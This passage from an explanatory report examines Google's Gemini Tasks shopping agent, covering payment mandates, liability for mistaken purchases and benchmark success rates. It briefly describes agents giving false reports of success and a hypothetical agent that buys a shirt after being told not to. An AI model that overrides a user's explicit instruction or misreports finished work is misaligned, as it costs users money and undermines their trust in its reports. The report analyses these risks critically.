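The card company learns less about the order than the shop does. The Payment Mandate identifies the basket by its code, so the card company can confirm that $60 is within the limit without knowing the jacket's size. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) describes this as a wider problem for banks, which may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorised. In a dispute, someone would have to bring together the two mandates and their receipts. Version 0.2 explains how to verify them, but not how long companies must keep them or how to settle the dispute.

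### Which cards, countries and shops are covered

Google named American Express, Mastercard and Visa as partners, but only "supported cards" from those networks work, and there is no published list of the banks involved. Payment appears to have begun in the US.

Google has not said whether the agent can pay at any online checkout or only at participating shops. The full AP2 process requires the shop to take part, since it must sign the basket and check the mandate. But when the user approves the final basket, the specification allows an ordinary online checkout to replace much of that process. Gemini might therefore be able to pay at many shops that accept Google Pay, including some that have not adopted AP2.

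Agentic checkout, a related feature that lets an AI agent buy a product through Google Pay, had narrower limits. According to Google's help page in June, it was available only in the US, in English and at selected shops. Google also said there that the purchase would not go through if the price rose after the user confirmed it. If the jacket went up from $60 to $70, the order would fail even though $70 is below the $100 cap. It is not clear whether Tasks has the same protection.

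Agentic checkout did not accept promo codes in June. Gemini used one to save $10 on Woodward's charger in November, so either Google has changed the feature or Tasks pays another way. The June list of shops may therefore not apply to Tasks.

At a shop where the agent can't use a token, the user may be able to take over and type in the card details. The agent could still have saved the user some time, but there might be no AP2 record of what the user authorised.

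### What UCP would change

To buy the jacket on a website, the agent has to use pages designed for people. It could click "L" instead of "M", miss a delivery charge, or get stuck when the shop moves a button. Under the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), the shop would send product, basket and order data directly to the agent, so the agent would not have to find them on a page.

This would prevent errors in clicking and reading. It should also reduce false reports of success, because the shop would send the order's result as data instead of a page the agent could misread. Bot detection should also be less of an obstacle.

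The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) can also carry the AP2 mandates. According to its specification, the shop signs its checkout terms, and the company running the agent adds a signature that covers both the terms and the shop's signature. These signatures make it hard for either side to claim later that the price or basket was different.

But UCP would not correct a bad choice. If the user asks for "my usual size" and the agent finds a large in an old order, it can send the shop a valid order for a large, even if that size is wrong. The agent would also still need the website, or another route, to buy from any shop that has not adopted UCP.

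Google said on 17 November that it would bring UCP to Gemini next. By early December, it had not announced that UCP was available in Tasks.

### A $60 jacket in the wrong size

Suppose the jacket arrives in large. The $100 cap could not have prevented this mistake, because the large also cost $60, and neither could a tighter cap of $65. A cap limits how much the user can lose, but it doesn't stop the agent from buying the wrong item when it costs the same as the right one.

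A confirmation would have caught the mistake only if the approval screen showed the size and the user read it. Users can ask the agent to list the size, colour, quantity, delivery address and total each time it requests approval.

AP2's checks depend on what the user approved and where the error arose, as the table shows.

| What happened | Would the $100 cap catch it? | Would a confirmation catch it? | Would the shop's AP2 check catch it? |
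|---|---|---|---|
| The agent chose a large, and the user approved that basket | No | Only if the screen showed the size and the user read it | No, because the basket matches the approval |
| The user pre-approved a medium, and the agent chose a large | No | There is none at purchase | Yes, if the size is among the recorded limits |
| The user pre-approved a jacket without specifying a size | No | There is none at purchase | No |
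| The agent ordered a medium, and the shop sent a large | No | No | No, but the record helps to show the shop's mistake |

In the second row, the record also has to be right. The agent writes the limits the user approves, so if it misunderstands the request and writes "large", the shop will check the order against the wrong size. The user's best chance to catch the mistake is when they approve the limits.

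How much the user loses depends first on the shop's return policy. If the shop gives a full refund and pays for return postage, the user loses only time. If the user has to pay $8 for postage, they lose that amount. If the jacket was a final sale, they could lose the full $60, unless the card company covers it. The agent should therefore check the return policy before it asks for approval, and the user can ask for this check in the request.

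### A mistaken purchase is not always an unauthorised one

US law protects customers much better against theft than against a poor choice by someone they asked to shop for them. Backbase, which sells software to banks, explains the difference in its guide *AI in banking*. Regulation E, the federal rule on debit card payments and other electronic transfers, limits a customer's loss to $50 if they report an unauthorised transfer within two days. The limit rises if they wait longer, and it doesn't apply to payments they authorised. In Backbase's example, a person who gives a friend a card to buy a sandwich can't expect a refund from the bank if the friend buys a Tesla.

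Credit cards come under separate rules, but they raise the same question about whether the customer authorised the purchase.

A purchase made by a thief with a stolen card is plainly unauthorised. But if the user asks for a medium jacket and the agent buys a large, the bank can argue that the user authorised the agent to buy a jacket and that it did so badly. Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* quotes Aaron Painter, the chief executive of the identity company Nametag, as saying, "If you authorize AI to act, the banks view it as your responsibility."

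The customer can reasonably reply that permission to spend money doesn't cover every purchase within the budget. PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* (2026) gives the example of a person who tells an agent to book a holiday for under $3,000. That person has approved a budget, but not every choice the agent makes. The argument is stronger if the agent ignores a clear instruction than if it has to guess.

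The user's claim is stronger still if the agent had no permission to buy at all. In Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), the researcher Aashis Luitel imagines a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent orders one anyway. The shop has a valid order from the user's account, the agent's provider has the instruction not to buy, and the payment service has the charge. Each record is accurate, but none connects the charge to the instruction, so the user might struggle to prove to the bank that the agent was told not to buy.

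There seem to be few firm answers yet. Bramwell (2026), in *Can You Get Your Money Back*, calls the legal protections "murky". But the agent itself can't be held legally responsible under existing US law, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026), so a person or a company has to bear the loss.

### What the banks changed in the autumn

*Google shops for you* (2026), an episode of Kim Komando's technology radio programme, warned listeners on 22 November that their bank might not cover what an AI agent does with their account. The episode's summary gives no source, but the warning matches changes several large American banks had just made to their terms.

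TechCrunch had reported on those changes four days earlier, and *AI Agent Liability* (Inteligencia, 2026) summarises its report. Citi made customers responsible for what another company's AI tool does once they give it access to an account, even if a hacker takes over the tool. PNC and Citizens issued similar terms or warnings that week, and JPMorgan and Bank of America had announced similar policies in October. Wells Fargo's new terms were due to take effect on 24 November, according to *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다* (송, 2026).

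Citi does not apply the added liability to its own AI agents, so a customer could be better protected when using Citi's agent than when giving Gemini the same job.

It is less certain that these terms cover the rain jacket purchase. Citi's spokesperson described the concern as customers sharing their banking credentials, which an agent paying with a card token does not need. PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026) reported in October that outside agents could view customers' accounts at large banks but not move money on their own. Such rules may not cover a Google Pay purchase, but they would be much more likely to cover an errand in which Gemini signs in to the bank's website to pay a bill.

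However, Inteligencia also reports that the banks say they will not reverse transactions started by automated assistants, even mistaken ones. Read broadly, that could include card purchases. The terms of the card saved in Google Pay are worth checking, because the bank that issued it will usually handle the dispute.

### American Express's promise

American Express announced in April that it would protect customers from mistaken purchases by registered AI agents (Fortune, 2026). This protection could cover a purchase in the wrong size, since Nilson Report's *Amex to Protect Cardholders Against AI Agent Errors* lists the right item in the wrong size or colour among the errors agents could make.

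American Express' *The next generation of commerce* sets out several conditions for the protection. The card must be a US credit card issued by American Express. The company must have registered the agent, and the agent must have sent it a record of what the customer authorised. The customer must also try to return the item first, if possible. American Express would then cover the full price and other reasonable costs caused by the error, which might include the $8 postage.

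Whether a claim succeeds could depend on how the user worded the request. A request for a "medium" jacket is easy to check against the order, but American Express may reject a claim based on a subjective request, such as one for the "best" jacket or a "really nice" one.

A May version of the same page says the protection will apply "in the future" and promises a list of registered agents. It names Google among the companies supporting the project, but that does not mean Gemini is a registered agent. On 12 November, Kiplinger described American Express as the only credit card provider currently offering protection against agents' wrong purchases. A Gemini user should still confirm that the cover has started and includes Gemini before relying on it.

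Newsroom America also reports that Tasks users keep their cards' purchase protections. Such protections usually cover theft or damage, and may not help if the agent buys the wrong item and it arrives as ordered.

### What Google and regulators say

Google is not known to have promised refunds for the agent's mistakes in Tasks, and its guidance on related features suggests it would not give them. On its help page for the phone feature that operates Android apps, Google tells users they are responsible for Gemini's actions, "including mistakes and unexpected results like purchases". On the Agentic checkout page, it tells anyone who receives the wrong item to contact the shop.

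That is sensible advice if the shop packed the wrong jacket. If the agent ordered the wrong one, the shop did nothing wrong and may owe the customer only what its return policy offers. Link, a digital wallet that AI agents can use, sends customers to the shop about a damaged or missing item, and to the company behind the agent if the agent chose the wrong product. Under that approach, a Gemini user would complain to Google, though Google might still refuse to pay.

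Robinhood, an investment app, has more explicit terms, which make customers responsible for "all risk for orders placed by your AI agent", according to American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*. The article also reports that regulators have not agreed on who is responsible when an agent fails or enables fraud.

On 7 December, PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026) reported that regulators were examining whether lenders are unfairly trying to make customers liable for AI agents. That could lead banks to change their terms, but users can't count on that yet.

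Kiplinger recommends turning on instant payment alerts and giving the agent a separate account with a limited balance. If something goes wrong, it advises users to contact the bank quickly, dispute the charge in writing, withdraw the agent's access and take screenshots of the transactions. A screenshot of the original request would also help, since it may be the user's only record of what they asked the agent to buy.

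The AI AGENT Act, which Senator Mark Warner introduced in the US Senate on 21 July, would improve those records. According to Luitel's article in Fortune, it would generally require agents that act for users to keep real-time records of what they do. It would also direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency, to identify or develop ways of verifying that a user gave an agent authority. But it would not expressly require companies to link the agent's records with those of the shop and the payment service, so a user charged for a shirt they had told the agent not to buy might still have to connect the records themselves.

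## Can a success rate be given?

No success rate can yet be given for Gemini Tasks. The reviews contain too few trials, and the tests that do produce rates measured other Gemini models in other software. In the test closest to real errands, published in April, the two better Gemini models completed 19% and 10% of its errands. Tasks now runs on a newer model, can use the customer's own accounts and can ask for help, so it probably does better, but how much better is unclear.

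### Why the reviews don't add up to a rate

Most reviewers tried each errand once. If a reviewer tried five errands and all five succeeded, that would rule out only true success rates below 55%, at the usual 95% confidence level. An agent with a 55% success rate would complete all five about one time in 20 (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05).

To show that the agent succeeds at least 95% of the time, a tester would need 59 successes in a row. With one failure, the tester would need 93 tries.

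These sums are also valid only if the errands are a fair sample of what people ask for, but reviewers choose errands that make a good article. Comparing televisions at four shops is harder than most shopping, while repeating a coffee order is easier.

The product also kept changing. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists Gemini 3.5 Flash in May, 3.6 Flash in July, 3.7 Flash in August, 3.8 Flash in September and Gemini 4 Argon in October. Reviewers used Spark with at least two of these models. A success rate that pooled a trial from May with one from November would therefore combine results from two different products.

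Reviewers also differed on what counted as a completed errand. Schwartz accepted a basket that awaited approval, and Singh accepted orders left at the payment button. If an agent fills ten baskets and pays for none, its success rate is 100% if a filled basket counts as success, but 0% if the purchase must be completed.

### How small errors add up

An agent that rarely fails at any one step can still fail many errands, because an errand on a website takes many steps and most of them have to go right. If an errand has 20 essential steps and each succeeds 98% of the time, independently of the others, the errand succeeds 67% of the time (0.98 to the power of 20). At 99.5% per step, it succeeds 90% of the time.

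Twenty steps may be too few. *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that Gemini 3 Flash used a median of 45 browser actions on the errands it completed. If all 45 had to succeed, an agent that got each action right 98% of the time would complete only 40% of such errands. That exaggerates the problem, since some actions only scroll or look at the page again.

The calculation treats every error as final, so it underestimates the success rate of an agent that corrects some of its mistakes. If the agent catches and repairs half of its errors, the effect is the same as raising its per-step accuracy from 98% to 99%, and the 20-step errand succeeds 82% of the time. If it repairs three quarters of them, the errand succeeds 90% of the time.

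One error can also lead to more. Zhang and colleagues describe three agents trying to create a meeting poll on Doodle, a scheduling website. One of them, Qwen 3.5, began clicking through the calendar one week at a time, switched to the month view because this would take too long, and finished in about four and a half minutes. Gemini 3 Flash sent the browser a badly formed command, then kept sending variations of it. It got the same error on 125 of its 163 turns and ran out of time.

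An agent cannot detect some errors. In a DoorDash order from the same tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model, judged both items in the basket to be correct and went to the checkout. Its checkout request lacked the basket's identifying number, so the request could not have placed an order, however carefully the model checked the basket.

Attempts also aren't independent when a website blocks the agent. The blocked errand may fail every time while another errand succeeds every time, so a good average doesn't help a user who needs the blocked one.

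### What tests on live websites have measured

ClawBench has 153 errands, including purchases, appointments and job applications, on 144 real websites. The agent works on the live site, and the testers' software blocks only the last request, which would place the order or send the form. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then compares a recording of the run with a person's run and gives a pass or a fail. When people judged runs by two of the tested models, they agreed with 93% of Claude's verdicts on one model and 85% on the other.

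Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 33.3% of the 153 errands, the most of the eight models tested. Gemini 3 Flash completed 19.0%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 9.8% and the small Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite 3.3%. On the 16 shopping errands, the gap was wider, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 completing 62% and Gemini 3 Flash 19%. On 68 of the 153 errands, all eight models failed.

Even a pass did not always mean that the agent had made the final click. The eight models passed 215 of their 1,224 runs, but only 111 runs triggered the block on the last request, so at least 104 passes came from runs that did not trigger it. The rules allow such a pass if something stops the agent at a permitted point after it has done all the earlier steps. For a second version of the test, with 130 errands, NAIL Group's *ClawBench Leaderboard* gives one figure for runs whose last request went to the right place and another for runs where the contents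 of that request also satisfied the judge.

There are good reasons to expect Tasks to do better than the Gemini models in ClawBench. Those models are from December 2025 and early 2026, and they ran in OpenClaw, a general agent program, instead of Google's own software. Each run began in a fresh browser profile, without the signed-in accounts that Tasks can use in the customer's Chrome, and no user was there to help. Of the 26 Claude Sonnet 4.6 failures that Zhang and colleagues examined closely, eight involved bot detection, seven stopped before the final submission and five had trouble at sign-in. A Tasks user could have rescued some of these by approving the order or signing in. The four in which the agent chose the wrong version of a product would have been harder to rescue, unless the user noticed the mistake in the basket.

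ClawBench was easier than real life in one respect, because it left out errands that required a code sent to a phone, an identity check or a real payment that the testers could not safely block, all of which a Tasks user may encounter.

The better-known test is Online-Mind2Web, with 300 tasks on 136 live websites. *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue et al., 2025) introduced it in April 2025, when most agents completed about 30% of the tasks. By October, the best score in the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), a Princeton project that runs agents independently, was 42.3%. That same month, VentureBeat reported 65.7% for Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, a Google model built to operate browsers. Browser Use, a company that sells browser agents, has since reached 97% and lists OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at 93%.

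GPT-5.4 scored only 6.5% on ClawBench. Part of the gap is due to the software, since GPT-5.4 often stopped early in OpenClaw. But the tasks also differ, and many in Online-Mind2Web only require the agent to find something. Steel.dev, which tracks such scores, gives the example of opening the reviews of a recipe with beef sirloin. An agent can do very well on these tasks and still fail to complete a purchase.

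The same model can also get very different scores on the same test. Claude Sonnet 4 got 61.0% in the results that VentureBeat reported, but 40.0% and 36.7% in Princeton's runs with two different agent programs. Steel.dev warns that human and automatic judges can disagree about the same agent. Google wrote in notes on its own 2025 tests that companies run a benchmark on different dates and leave out different tasks, which makes their self-reported scores hard to compare.

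In Google's announcement, *Introducing Gemini 4 Hydrogen*, Kavukcuoglu (2026) describes the model, which runs the free version of Tasks, as built for "reliable agentic workflows and everyday tasks". This design goal doesn't show how often a booking will go through. The newest scores for other Gemini 4 models come from professional work. Snorkel AI's *Knowledge Work* gives pass rates on 122 such tasks of 45.9% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 40.2% for Gemini 4 Argon.

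| Test | What the agent had to do | Gemini result | Main differences from Gemini Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClawBench, April 2026 | 153 errands on 144 live sites, with the last request blocked | 19.0% (3 Flash), 9.8% (3.1 Pro) | Older models, other software, no user to help |
| Online-Mind2Web, October 2025 | Up to 300 tasks on 136 live sites, many of them lookups | 65.7% (2.5 Computer Use) | Much older model; less buying and booking |
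| Snorkel AI, late 2026 | 122 professional tasks | 45.9% (4 Carbon), 40.2% (4 Argon) | Different models and a different kind of work |

### One correct answer and four

A user who reorders groceries every week needs the agent to be right every week, and an ordinary score doesn't measure that. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google study from November, tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture aren't steaming. The questions come in families of four close variants.

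The best five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants of a question. A small error rate would add up to about this drop, since four independent answers that are each 97% likely to be right have an 89% chance of all being right.

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text. An agent that works from screenshots could similarly miss which size is highlighted or which date is greyed out, and thinking for longer might not help. A connector would avoid this problem. But the exam contains no websites or errands, so 86% is not an estimate of Tasks' success rate either.

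Princeton's *Provider*, a page of results for Google's models, includes Gemini 3.5 Flash, the model that ran Spark in May. The model scored 80.8% on simulated airline customer service, with a consistency score of 0.78 out of 1. The older Gemini 3.1 Pro scored slightly higher on both, at 82.1% and 0.81. Repeated runs of the same job could therefore differ noticeably, even if the website stayed the same between visits.

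### Does it save the user any time?

An errand that the user has to watch may save clicks but not time. Singh opened the November phone review by asking readers whether they want to spend their time watching Gemini use their phone.

Zhang and colleagues provide the best timing data. People took a median of 4 minutes 26 seconds per ClawBench errand, compared with 12 minutes for Gemini 3 Flash and about 15 and a half for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For the errands each model completed, the medians were about 10 and 11 minutes, respectively. Compared with doing the errand themselves, a user who watched Gemini 3 Flash from start to finish would typically have lost more than five minutes when it succeeded and more when it failed.

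The comparison may be a little unfair to the agent, because the people were annotators working on prepared errands, and someone new to a website would be slower. Gemini Tasks may also be faster now, since Google announced a speed-up in July. None of the reviews timed the agent against a person doing the same errand.

The calculation changes if the user can leave while the agent works. Suppose that writing the request, approving the plan and checking the order take 90 seconds in total, and that doing the errand by hand would take the median 4 minutes 26 seconds. A success then saves nearly three minutes, while a failure wastes the 90 seconds because the user still has to do the errand. The agent has to succeed about 34% of the time for the user to break even. At Gemini 3 Flash's 19% success rate, the user would lose about 40 seconds per errand on average, while at 90% they would save about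 two and a half minutes.

This leaves out the time it takes to return a wrong purchase, which could cancel the time saved by dozens of correct ones. It also leaves out the effect of interruptions. A request to approve a water filter order takes only a few seconds to answer, but if it arrives during a meeting, it distracts the user from the discussion.

Delegation should help most when an errand involves long waits and little checking, such as holding on the phone or watching for a price to fall. It should help least with a quick purchase from a familiar shop, which the user could finish before the agent had loaded the order history.

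### What a fair test would need

A useful test could be fairly small, with thirty errands each run ten times, for a total of 300 runs. Before the first run, the testers would write the errands, some easy and some hard, and the exact correct result for each. The OSU NLP Group, which runs Online-Mind2Web, grades difficulty by the number of steps a person needs, with one to five counted as easy and 11 or more as hard. A few errands should contain ordinary traps, such as an expired discount code or a jacket that is sold out in medium.

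If 240 of the 300 runs succeeded, the overall rate would be 80%, give or take about five percentage points if the runs were independent. Ten attempts at the same shop have a lot in common, though, so the real uncertainty would be larger. The rate for any one errand would be even less certain, since ten successes out of ten would show only that the true rate was at least 74%.

At the Pro plan's August limit of 20 browser requests a day, the runs would take 15 days, and Google could change the model in that time. The testers should run every errand once before repeating any, so that a change halfway through affects all the errands equally. They should also keep the country, plan and signed-in accounts the same, and test the local and remote browsers separately.

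The agent would have to pay with a real card. ClawBench blocks the last request, which is cheap and safe but misses problems such as a declined card, a fraud check or an item that sells out at the checkout. The testers could limit the cost by ordering inexpensive goods with free returns. They could also ask restaurants for permission before booking, since 50 false reservations would be unfair to a small business. An errand would count as finished only when the shop or restaurant confirmed it, whatever the agent reported.

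Each time Gemini stops, the record should give the page and the reason: a request for confirmation, a takeover by the user, a refusal by the website or by Gemini, a mistake or a timeout. *BrowserArena*, which tests agents on tasks submitted by users, used people's feedback on individual steps to identify three recurring problems that an overall score would have hidden: CAPTCHAs, pop-up banners and going directly to web addresses.

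An alert tester can make the agent look better than it is by catching its mistakes when it asks for confirmation. If the tester rejects a basket containing a jacket in the wrong size and the agent then corrects it, the errand is finished, but a less careful user would have bought the wrong jacket. The testers should count these errands separately. They should also record how long the agent took, how much of that time the user had to spend on the errand, and how long a person takes to do the same errand without the agent.

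Judging the runs would not be prohibitively expensive. Careerflow's *Submit Your Agent for Evaluation* offers human scoring of all 300 Online-Mind2Web runs for $3,500, and scoring 300 errands with receipts might cost about the same.

The testers should then publish every run. Browserbase's *Training & evaluating browser agents* did this with 3,772 runs checked by people, and criticised quietly dropping tasks from a benchmark. This would be especially misleading for Gemini Tasks. If a shop blocked the agent in all ten runs and the testers removed that errand as broken, the success rate would go up even though customers still could not use the agent at that shop.
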